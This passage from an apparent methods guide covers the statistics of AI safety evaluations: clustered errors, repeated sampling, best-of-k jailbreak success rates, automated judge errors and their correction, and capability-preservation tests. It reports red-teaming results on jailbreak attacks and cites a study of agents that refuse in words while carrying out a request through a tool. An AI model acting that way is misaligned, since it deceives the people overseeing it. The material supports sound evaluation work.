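| 20 families of 25 prompts, one response each | 500 | 2.5 pp |
| 20 families of 25 prompts, ten responses each | 5,000 | 2.3 pp |
| 20 families of 50 prompts, one response each | 1,000 | 2.3 pp |
| 40 families of 25 prompts, one response each | 1,000 | 1.7 pp |

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no harmful outputs. If the true harm rate is 1% and the 500 prompts are unrelated, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs is 0.7%. With 20 families of 25 and ρ = 0.1, it rises to about 8% under a beta-binomial model, in which each family draws its own harm rate from a beta distribution. Substituting the effective sample size of 147 into the usual formula gives 23%, which is much too high. Kaur therefore treats that substitution only as a rough guide and recommends the beta-binomial model for reporting an upper limit.

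The value of 0.1 is an illustration, and measured correlations can be far higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions on the same rule averaged 0.90. The benchmark was therefore equivalent to only about 130 independent questions, and accounting for the correlation widened the 95% interval for a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

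Miller calculated standard errors with and without adjusting for clustering, using Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the unclustered one.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Ratio of standard errors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, several questions per passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
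| RACE-H, several questions per passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM, each question in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information about a model's average score. MGSM is the closest parallel to a safety benchmark enlarged by translation. Its 2,500 items are ten translations of 250 questions, and they provide about as much information as 710 independent questions.

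### Clustered standard errors

A tester doesn't have to estimate ρ to allow for clustering. Apart from a negligible correction, Miller's clustered standard error is

SE = √(Σ D²) / n.

To find D for a family, the tester subtracts the overall average from each score in the family and adds the results. The values of D are small when failures are spread evenly across families and large when a few families contain most of them.

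Suppose the 100 prompts in the running example form ten families of ten, and A also fails on every prompt where B fails.

| Family | A unsafe | B unsafe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | 0 in each | 0 in each | 0 in each |

Model A averages one failure per family, so its values of D are 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four families and −1 for each of the other six. Their squares add up to 20, so the standard error is √20 / 100, or 4.5 points, compared with 3.0 from the ordinary formula.

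For a paired comparison, the tester applies the same formula to the prompt-by-prompt differences between the models. The average difference is half a failure per family, and the squared deviations from that average add up to 6.5. This gives a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.2 if the tester ignores the families. The design effect is 1.4 for the comparison, smaller than the 2.2 for A's own score, because families that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, so part of the clustering cancels in the differences.

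Applying the design effect from a single model's score to a paired comparison can thus overstate the uncertainty. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, gives this reason for not applying its between-prompt correction to comparisons of models that answered the same prompts. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes from its corrected intervals that three leading models within a point of each other cannot be distinguished. That may be right, but all three answered the same questions, so the clustered standard error of their differences is the better measure of uncertainty.

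Ten families are too few for this formula to be reliable. If A's ten failures had fallen one per family, every D would be zero and so would the standard error. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level have false-positive rates of 8% to 12%. A common partial remedy is to replace 1.96 with the larger critical value from the t distribution, 2.26 for ten families.

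The bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. For a benchmark of 60 families, the computer draws 60 families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the prompts in each chosen family, together with both models' responses, and recalculates the difference. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Who Gets Named* used 10,000 rounds for some of its results, treating all the answers to one prompt as a family.

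Drawing individual prompts instead would break up the families and reproduce the error the tester wants to avoid. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages. It is more useful for scores without a simple formula, such as expected maximum toxicity. The bootstrap can't make up for having few families, because it only reuses the ones in the benchmark.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a family. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that this depends on how researchers drew the sample, not on correlation alone. If a benchmark's 20 jailbreak templates were chosen from many possible ones, the templates are families. SORRY-Bench's 44 topics are not families if they are all the topics that the claim covers, because another version of the benchmark would have the same topics. The uncertainty then comes from the prompts within each topic.

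### Several responses to the same prompt

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a family, and ρ is then the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, ρ is one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the score by a third, four reduce it by half, and adding more can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

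If the responses to one prompt have correlation ρ, they count as at most 1/ρ independent responses, however many there are. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate each item ten times and found values of ρ between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. In *Who Gets Named*, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The 20 answers to a prompt had a correlation of 0.26, so the 2,400 answers counted as about 407 independent ones.

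Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether AI agents refuse a request in words while carrying it out through a software tool. They ran each configuration three times and treated the runs as independent, which they acknowledge makes the standard errors too small. Of 18 comparisons between system prompts, 16 were significant after correction for multiple tests. When they kept only one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of those 16 remained significant.

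This check is useful but incomplete. The 84 remaining results per group come from 42 scenarios, each in two wordings, so some are still related. Treating them as independent tends to overstate the evidence for a difference. The test also treats the groups as separate samples, although the same scenarios appeared under every system prompt, and ignoring this pairing tends to understate the evidence. Averaging the three runs would have preserved more information than discarding two of them. The largest effects, of up to 57 points, would probably remain significant under any reasonable analysis.

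*The Instability of Safety*, first released in December 2025, measured how often refusals change. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open models. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. An automated judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

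For the Llama model, Larsen then checked how well a few responses predicted the majority label among all 20. One response matched it 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95.1% and ten matched it 97.8%. He recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten if the test mixes temperatures. At the two higher temperatures, three responses matched the majority 95% to 96% of the time, and Larsen says that exceeding 97% requires all five responses at each temperature. But those five match their own majority by definition, so the study can't show how many are enough.

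The advice is most useful for deciding how to label an individual prompt. It is less useful for estimating a model's overall unsafe rate, because one response per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate. The majority label can also hide a risk. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time and otherwise refuses, the majority label is "refusal" however many responses the tester collects. For the overall rate, averaging the responses to each prompt is better than taking a majority vote.

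Instability was also concentrated in certain topics. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, no single label covered at least 80% of the responses, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were that unstable. Some of the instability came from the judge, which occasionally gave identical responses different labels. A tester with a limited budget could therefore start with a few responses per prompt and collect more only where the labels differ, although this would miss prompts that rarely fail. The tester should decide in advance when to collect extra responses.

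### Success in any of k attempts

Many jailbreak papers count a request as broken if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the resulting success rate is a share of requests, not responses, and that it rises with k even if no single attempt becomes more effective.

In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, their Qwen3 judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests. Both results are valid, but the first applies to a user who asks once and the second to a user who asks 100 times. The second rate, 50%, still has a sample size of 50 requests, not 5,000 responses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%.

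The number and arrangement of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests and a nested-fiction attack on 32%, but the rewriting attack had up to 25 attempts and the nested-fiction attack had one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both up to five, the nested-fiction attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole change.

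A tester who has stored several independent responses per request can calculate the rate for any smaller number of attempts. If c of N responses to a request are harmful, the chance that k of them, drawn at random, include at least one harmful response is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. With 2 harmful responses in 20, the chance is 10% for one attempt and 45% for five. Averaging this over the requests gives a curve that readers can use to compare attacks at the same number of attempts. The formula does not apply to attacks that learn from earlier attempts.

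Kaur describes an older case that mixes the two kinds of rate. The model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give 0.24%, which is wrong because it divides a number of prompts by a number of responses.

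The rate per response, which matters to someone who asks once, cannot be determined from the published figures. If a prompt counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur notes that in one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were affected. The responses to that prompt clearly varied, but they were not independent draws at the overall rate.

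### Claims about a training method

A developer releasing a particular model needs to know how that model behaves. A researcher who claims that one training method produces safer models than another also needs to know how much the results would change if the models were retrained. If the researcher trains only one model with each method, comparing them can show that one model is safer, but not that its training method generally produces safer models, however many prompts the researcher uses.

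Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, calculate how many training runs are needed to support a claim of equal performance. Their example uses image models that also detect unfamiliar images. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. Knopov had trained two models with each of two methods. The methods' average scores were 0.702 and 0.708, and the margin for calling them equal was 0.01.

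The difference of 0.006 looks comfortably small, but its 90% interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043, so the two one-sided tests could not establish equivalence. More test images would have helped little, because sampling of images accounted for only about 14% of the estimated variance between runs. The number of runs per method needed for 80% power is approximately

n = 2s² × (1.645 + 1.28)² / margin²,

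where s is the standard deviation between runs. With s = 0.008, this gives 11, and an adjustment for small samples raises it to 12. A simulation based on the same figures found that two runs per method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical.

The figure of 12 is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the estimate of s comes from four runs. The required number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to the thousands. The calculation also assumes that the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the observed 0.006, 12 runs per method would give 36% power, and 80% power would require about 42 runs per method. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, followed by a new calculation.

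The standard deviation between runs can vary greatly from one test to another. Knopov and Shvai also examined 25 copies of the language model BERT, which its makers had trained from different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. Showing that two methods are equal to within one point would take about 636 runs per method on the third task, while they suggest at least five for the other two. A safety researcher therefore can't assume that s from a capability test applies to refusals.

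The usual bootstrap resamples only the test items, so it leaves out the variation between training runs. In simulations where training seeds mattered most, Knopov and Shvai found that its nominal 95% interval contained the true difference about 53% of the time, and adding runs did not improve this. When they resampled both runs and items, coverage rose to 84% with two runs per method and to 94% to 95% with five to eight.

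Earlier studies had already shown that training seeds matter. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) separated the sources of variance in machine-learning benchmarks, and Knopov and Shvai cite them for the finding that data sampling and arbitrary training choices often change scores by as much as the improvements that papers report. Knopov and Shvai also cite Madaan and colleagues (2024), who measured the variance due to seeds in language-model benchmarks. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) combines retraining with a bootstrap of the test set to estimate how much each contributes to the variance. Knopov and Shvai add a calculation of how many runs are needed to show that two methods are equal, which can be many more than are needed to detect a large difference.

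Few groups can pretrain a large language model 12 times. Safety training usually starts from an existing model and costs much less, so a researcher may be able to repeat it with several seeds. The claim then covers the safety method applied to that starting model. A researcher who can afford only one run can still make a claim about the resulting model.

### What hierarchical models add

A hierarchical model estimates variation at several levels together, for example between categories, between prompts within a category and between responses to one prompt. *HiBayES*, a software framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, fits such models to AI evaluations. It uses Bayesian estimation, so each result comes with a probability distribution.

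The main practical benefit is that estimates for categories with little data can use data from the others. Suppose a category has 3 unsafe responses to 10 prompts, and the other categories suggest that rates follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has a mean of 10%. The estimate for the category is then (3 + 1) / (10 + 10), or 20%, instead of 30%. With 300 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts, the estimate would be almost 30%. This makes estimates for small categories less erratic, but it can also understate the risk in a category with an unusually high unsafe rate. A safety report should therefore give the raw counts as well.

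UK AISI demonstrated the framework in three settings. For one model on several benchmarks, it handled unequal numbers of questions without discarding any. For two models across several subject areas, its estimates of the differences were similar to those from ordinary t-tests but gave more detail about uncertainty. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, many tasks were solved either every time or never, and a statistical model that allowed for this extra variation fitted better than a simple binomial one.

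For a single comparison of two models, clustered standard errors are usually enough. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a basic hierarchical model captures the same correlation within families as Miller's formula if the correlation is similar in every family. When some templates produce near-duplicates and others produce varied prompts, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the basic hierarchical model uses one average correlation for all of them. A hierarchical model is more useful when the tester wants estimates for many categories, or when the data include repeated responses, several attack runs and several trained models.

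## Allowing for errors by automated judges

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. In most safety tests, an automated judge assigns the labels because people cannot read thousands of responses, and the judge sometimes labels unsafe responses safe or safe responses unsafe. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. "Truly" here means as careful human reviewers would decide, although they make mistakes too.

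If the true unsafe rate is p, the judge flags some responses correctly and others by mistake. The observed rate q is the sum of the two:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging gives

q = (1 − specificity) + J × p, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for models A and B, the first term cancels when we subtract one rate from the other:

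q_A − q_B = J × (p_A − p_B).

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a J of 0.85. It turns true rates of 10% and 5% into observed rates of 13.5% and 9.25%, so a gap of 5 points appears as 4.25 points.

### The cost in prompts

The smaller gap and the extra noise both increase the number of prompts a comparison needs. The table uses the earlier formula with the observed rates, 80% power, and separate prompts for each model.

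| Sensitivity | Specificity | Prompts per model, 10% against 5% | Prompts per model, 1% against 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 432 | 4,670 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 484 | 5,190 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 558 | 13,000 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 738 | 37,500 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 873 | 46,200 |

When harm is rare, false alarms weaken a comparison between models much more than misses do. If 10 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, the judge in the last row catches 9 of them and also flags about 50 of the 990 safe ones. Comparing two models' flagged responses then mostly means comparing false alarms. A developer choosing a judge for rare harms should therefore accept a fair number of misses in exchange for higher specificity.

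Judge errors also reduce the benefit of pairing. If A fails on every prompt where B fails, a paired comparison of failure rates of 10% and 5% needs 149 prompts when the labels are perfect. With the judge in the last row, it needs about 590, because independent labelling errors make some prompts discordant even though the models behaved alike on them.

Judge errors are an even bigger problem for jailbreak tests that make many attempts per request because, as Beyer and colleagues point out, every extra attempt is another chance for a false positive. If the judge has a specificity of 0.95 and its errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that it will count at least one of 25 harmless responses to a request as a successful jailbreak.

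### When shrinking a difference helps the developer

A superiority test remains valid if the judge has the same error rates for both models. When the models do not truly differ, the judge's labels have no expected difference either, so the test keeps its false-positive rate and only loses power.

Judge errors make a non-inferiority test too easy to pass. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the true unsafe rates are 10% for the old model and 13% for the new one. The new model is exactly at the margin, so it should pass only 5% of the time. But with a J of 0.85, the expected gap in the labels is 2.55 points, and the new model passes about 9% of the time with 1,000 prompts per model and 23% with 10,000. Adding prompts makes the problem worse because the estimated gap tends to fall closer to 2.55 points, which is below the margin. The tester could reduce the margin to 2.55 points, but this requires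 a good estimate of J.

Unsafe responses that the judge misses make an upper bound on a model's unsafe rate too low, while false alarms make it too high. At a specificity of 0.95, the judge would flag about 26 of a perfectly safe model's responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts.

### Errors that differ between models

A judge may wrongly flag safe responses from one model more often than from another, for instance because one model writes longer refusals or discusses the harmful topic before declining. The first term in the formula then no longer cancels. Suppose A's true unsafe rate is 10% and B's is 7%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If its specificity is 0.95 for A's responses but 0.90 for B's, the observed rates are 13.5% and 15.6%. B looks less safe than A even though it is safer, and a larger benchmark would make this wrong result more statistically significant.

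Something like this seems to have happened in the comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the automated labels gave o1 a lead of 8.6 points on StrongREJECT (p = 0.004). Human labels in an appendix to OpenAI's paper put the two models at 92% and 90%, and Beyer and colleagues calculate a p-value of about 0.38 from them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to +6.5 points, so the human labels show neither a clear lead for o1 nor that the models are equally safe.

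The judge understated Claude's safety by 11.1 points and o1's by 4.5. Equal error rates on both models cannot explain this difference, since they would have made a 2-point gap between the models smaller. Even if the judge flagged every unsafe response, it must also have wrongly flagged about 12% of Claude's safe responses and 5% of o1's.

Beyer and colleagues also looked for such differences on a much larger scale. They ran ten attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench requests, producing 5,269,564 responses. Two common judges labeled every response, HarmBench's classifier (based on Llama 2 13B) and StrongREJECT's (based on Gemma 2B). The StrongREJECT judge consistently gave lower attack success rates, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The size of the gap varied by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models, so the choice of judge could affect rankings more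 than it would if the gap were constant. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral model. At least one judge was wrong whenever the two disagreed, but the study cannot show which was closer to the truth because it had no human labels for these responses.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the language model used as the judge. The reported success rate of one attack, I-GCG, ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge. Their judges were open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and stronger ones might disagree less. Simpler methods, such as classifiers that look for standard refusal phrases, also make errors. In one of their examples, a model was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry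 detergent, but it warned parents about the danger instead. The classifier found no refusal phrases and counted the warning as a successful jailbreak.

Davis and colleagues propose a judge in which a language model reads only the response and infers what request it would answer. Another query then checks whether this reconstruction matches the real request better than several similar decoys do. The range for I-GCG fell from 82 points to 12. The method misses some real jailbreaks to avoid false alarms, which is sensible when harm is rare.

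A judge can reverse the result of a comparison if its error rates differ between the models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used judges to mark two models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a capability test with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 17.3 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

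Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) constructed an example in which a new prompt makes a model's feedback better but shorter, while the judge favours longer text. The judge's scores showed no difference between the prompts, although the true gain was 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. If such a bias hid a loss instead of a gain, a harmful change could pass a non-inferiority test.

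### Collecting a human-labelled sample

Every remedy starts with people labelling a sample of the responses the judge has labelled. The tester should draw this sample at random from each model's responses and, for a paired comparison, include both models' responses to the same prompts. Arawjo warns against using the same labels to improve the judge's instructions, even informally, because the judge will then look more accurate on the sample than it is on other responses.

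The reviewers should not know which model wrote a response or how the judge labelled it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, the labelling form showed reviewers the judge's verdict. A later check for bias had only 35% power to detect a 10-point effect, so it could not rule out that seeing the verdict had influenced them.

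Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence check about 100 responses by hand. This would expose a judge that has stopped working, but not the smaller differences in its accuracy between models that can decide a comparison. With 100 truly safe responses from each model and a specificity near 0.95, the 95% interval for the difference in specificity extends about 6 points either way. A difference that large could make equally safe models appear 5 points apart.

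High agreement with human labels does not by itself justify using a judge's labels uncorrected. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and run ordinary tests on the judge's labels if it is high. In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives about 37% of the time. This can happen because kappa measures the overall amount of disagreement, but not whether the disagreements favour one of the models being compared.

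### Correcting the rate

The oldest correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978, solves the first formula for the true rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / J.

An observed rate of 13.5% with the judge above becomes (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 10%. The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the human-labelled sample, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

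[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_safe + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m_unsafe] / J².

Here n is the number of responses with only a judge label, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m_safe and m_unsafe are the numbers of truly safe and truly unsafe responses in the human-labelled sample. Dividing by J² amplifies every source of error when the judge is weak. With 1,000 judge-labelled responses and a human-labelled sample of 180 safe and 20 unsafe ones, the standard error in this example is 2.3 points. Using the 200 human labels alone would give 2.1 points.

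So the correction can lose more precision than the judge's labels add. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction is worthwhile, assuming unlimited judge labels and equal sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity must each exceed about 0.93 if the true unsafe rate is 10%, and about 0.99 if it is 1%. They checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between model responses, and none met the condition for that task.

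The correction can also give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that told models not to give a firm diagnosis without enough evidence. Unsafe overconfidence fell from 49.3% to 24.7% by the main judge's labels, but by only 13.1 points by a second judge's. Three clinicians' reviews put the main judge's sensitivity at 1.00 and its specificity at 0.55, which is low enough that correcting the 24.7% would also give a negative rate.

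At a specificity of 0.55, the judge would flag 45% of safe responses, so an observed rate of 24.7% gives a corrected rate of −37%. That specificity therefore cannot apply to the responses under the new prompt. The clinicians' sets included many disputed or probably unsafe cases, on which the judge may have done worse than usual, and its errors may also have differed between the two prompts. Afrasyab sensibly concludes that the study supports the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

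Rate correction can still work when the human-labelled sample has a different unsafe rate from the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the share of positive cases in the labelled sample from about 51% to 30% or 70%. The average bias of rate correction stayed below 0.7 points, while the bias of the study's own method reached 14 points. But using one set of error rates for different models can distort the comparison between them. In Fiedler's biology example, it widened Gemma's false deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0. In mathematics, where the models were actually within 0.3 points of each other, it produced a significant deficit of 8.9 points, even though the interval for the difference in J included zero.

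### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The tester calculates the percentage of the large set that the judge flags as unsafe, then subtracts the amount by which the judge's percentage exceeds the human reviewers' on the labelled sample. Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of both the large set and the labelled sample, and reviewers find 10% of the sample unsafe. The judge's excess is 3.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 10%.

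A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample).

A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives the untuned method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned method has a smaller variance than rate correction in large samples. Their formulas give the following standard errors for the example judge, with 1,000 judge-labelled responses and 200 more that have both labels.

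| Method | True unsafe rate 10% | True unsafe rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 pp | 0.70 pp |
| Rate correction | 2.3 pp | 2.0 pp |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0 pp | 1.7 pp |
| Tuned version | 1.6 pp | 0.66 pp |

The tuned version makes 200 human labels as informative as about 373 when 10% of responses are unsafe, but only about 224 when 1% are. At 1%, both untuned corrections are much worse than ignoring the judge, and the sample would contain only about two unsafe responses, too few for an ordinary interval based on the standard error.

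The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which each human label is worth about one and a half labels used without the judge, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The example judge has a ρ² of 0.56 when 10% of responses are unsafe and 0.13 when 1% are. The same judge can therefore be good enough for a jailbreak benchmark but nearly useless for measuring rare failures in ordinary use.

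### How many human labels are enough

Several studies have checked whether corrected 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that rate correction with 200 human labels had coverage close to 95%, while intervals from the raw judge labels almost never contained the true rate. On Chatbot Arena, coverage was 95% to 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. In the simulations in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, prediction-powered inference with 50 human labels had coverage of 94% to 95%, and its intervals were 19 to 43 points wide.

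Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per model, and never fewer than 15. In simulations with randomly chosen labels, corrected tests kept their false-positive rates near 5%. That many labels may be enough for valid statistics but too few for adequate power. The method can still fail when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology example, the tuned version correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

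*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) improves estimates of the unsafe rate when labels are few by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when combined with grouping responses by the judge's confidence. The method introduces some bias, so it is better suited to estimating a rate than to supporting a claim that must hold at a stated error level.

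To test claims that a failure rate is below a limit, Feng, Shen and colleagues (*Noisy but Valid*, 2026) convert the limit into the rate the judge would be expected to report for a model exactly at that limit. With the example judge, a true limit of 10% becomes 13.5%. The observed rate must then be far enough below 13.5% to cover the uncertainty in both the test and the judge's estimated error rates. This controls the risk of certifying an unsafe model, but it has much less power than a test with known error rates, and with a poor judge it has less power than human labels alone. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods had more power, but they keep the explicit error rates because these help a tester choose a judge.

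The same formulas give the number of labels needed to compare two models. With unlimited judge labels and the tuned method, detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 5% takes about 213 human labels per model, compared with 432 without a judge. Detecting a difference between 1% and 0.5% takes about 4,160, compared with 4,670, so the judge reduces human labeling by only about 11%.

Reviewing every flagged response is more efficient when harm is rare. If people remove all the false alarms, the example judge's specificity rises to 1, and comparing 1% with 0.5% takes about 5,190 prompts per model instead of 46,200. The judge would flag about 590 responses across both models, few enough for people to read. Beyer and colleagues recommend this kind of screening, particularly for attacks with many attempts.

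The review does not catch harmful responses that the judge missed. If the judge misses the same share for both models, the comparison is still fair, but both measured rates are too low. Reading a random sample of unflagged responses can reveal a large problem but not a small one. If a sample of 300 contains nothing harmful, up to 1% of the unflagged responses could still be harmful, which is as high as the rate the tester set out to measure.

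## Testing that capability has been preserved

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 exam questions correctly before safety training and 792 afterwards. It now misses 54 questions that it used to get right and gets 46 right that it used to miss. McNemar's test gives p = 0.42, so the drop from 80.0% to 79.2% is not significant. On that basis, many papers would report that the training preserved the model's capability.

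The discordance rate is 10%, so the standard error of the difference is 1.0 points, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −2.8 to +1.2 points. This result supports the claim that capability was preserved if the developer decided beforehand that a loss of 3 points would be unacceptable, but not if the limit was 2 points.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) makes the usual argument that a new safety-training method preserves capability about as well as existing ones because, on three capability tests, every difference favouring an existing method falls within a 95% interval. One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. If two models get the same score but disagree on 10% of the questions, the 95% interval for the difference still extends 4.4 points either way.

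To show that capability was preserved, a test has to compare the safety-trained model with the same model before safety training. Matching a rival method is not enough, because that method may itself reduce capability. In one of the paper's experiments, a rival method reduced a model to single-digit accuracy on all three tests.

### The non-inferiority test

Let L be the true loss of accuracy and M the margin. The hypothesis to reject is that L ≥ M, and the claim is that L < M. The test statistic is the distance between the margin and the observed loss, measured in standard errors:

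z = (M − observed loss) / SE.

With a 2-point margin, the example gives z = (2 − 0.8) / 1.0 = 1.2 and a one-sided p-value of 0.12. With a 3-point margin, z is 2.2 and p is 0.014.

The confidence interval gives the same verdict if the model passes whenever the largest loss in the interval is smaller than the margin. With a 95% interval, a model whose true loss equals the margin passes 2.5% of the time, and with a 90% interval it passes 5% of the time. Drug trials usually use the 95% interval. The tester has to choose the interval in advance, because some results pass by one and fail by the other. With a 2.5-point margin, the model in the example would pass by the 90% interval, where the largest loss is 2.4 points, but fail by the 95% interval.

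An observed loss smaller than the margin is not enough to show that capability has been preserved. Kübler and colleagues mention an informal rule in research on compressed models that treats a drop of up to 2 points as negligible. If the true loss is exactly 2 points, the observed loss will be below 2 about half the time, however many questions the tester uses.

Both models must answer the same questions, and the same software must score their answers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, had to discard 36 public comparisons because the original and compressed models had no questions in common. Singh also scored one model's answers to GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with the two answer filters that come with the test. Accuracy was 23.2% with one filter and 56.6% with the other, partly because the stricter filter rejected answers containing a dollar sign. Safety training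 that changes only how a model words its answers could therefore look like a loss of mathematical ability.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, show one way to set up a preservation claim. They study models that choose among options written by the user, and trained some of them on text with typing errors. To check that this training did no harm on clean text, they compared accuracy question by question, with 95% intervals and a 2-point margin, and wrote down the analysis before the runs. They also used non-inferiority tests to find out how much training data an open model needs to match a commercial one. It needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples, depending on the dataset, except on one dataset where no amount they tried was enough.

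### When to use two one-sided tests

An equivalence claim also rules out a gain as large as the margin. The tester runs the non-inferiority test and a second test that rejects L ≤ −M. Both must succeed, so the p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two. With a 3-point margin, the p-values in the example are 0.014 for the loss and less than 0.001 for the gain, so equivalence holds. The 90% interval must then lie entirely between −M and +M, and here it runs from −2.4 to +0.8. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate because each test uses only one end of it.

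Claims of preserved capability usually need only a non-inferiority test. It isn't a problem if safety training makes a model better at mathematics, so the test doesn't need to rule out an improvement. An equivalence test is appropriate when a change in either direction would be a problem. For example, a developer may want to replace an expensive automated judge with a cheaper one without raising or lowering the measured unsafe rate.

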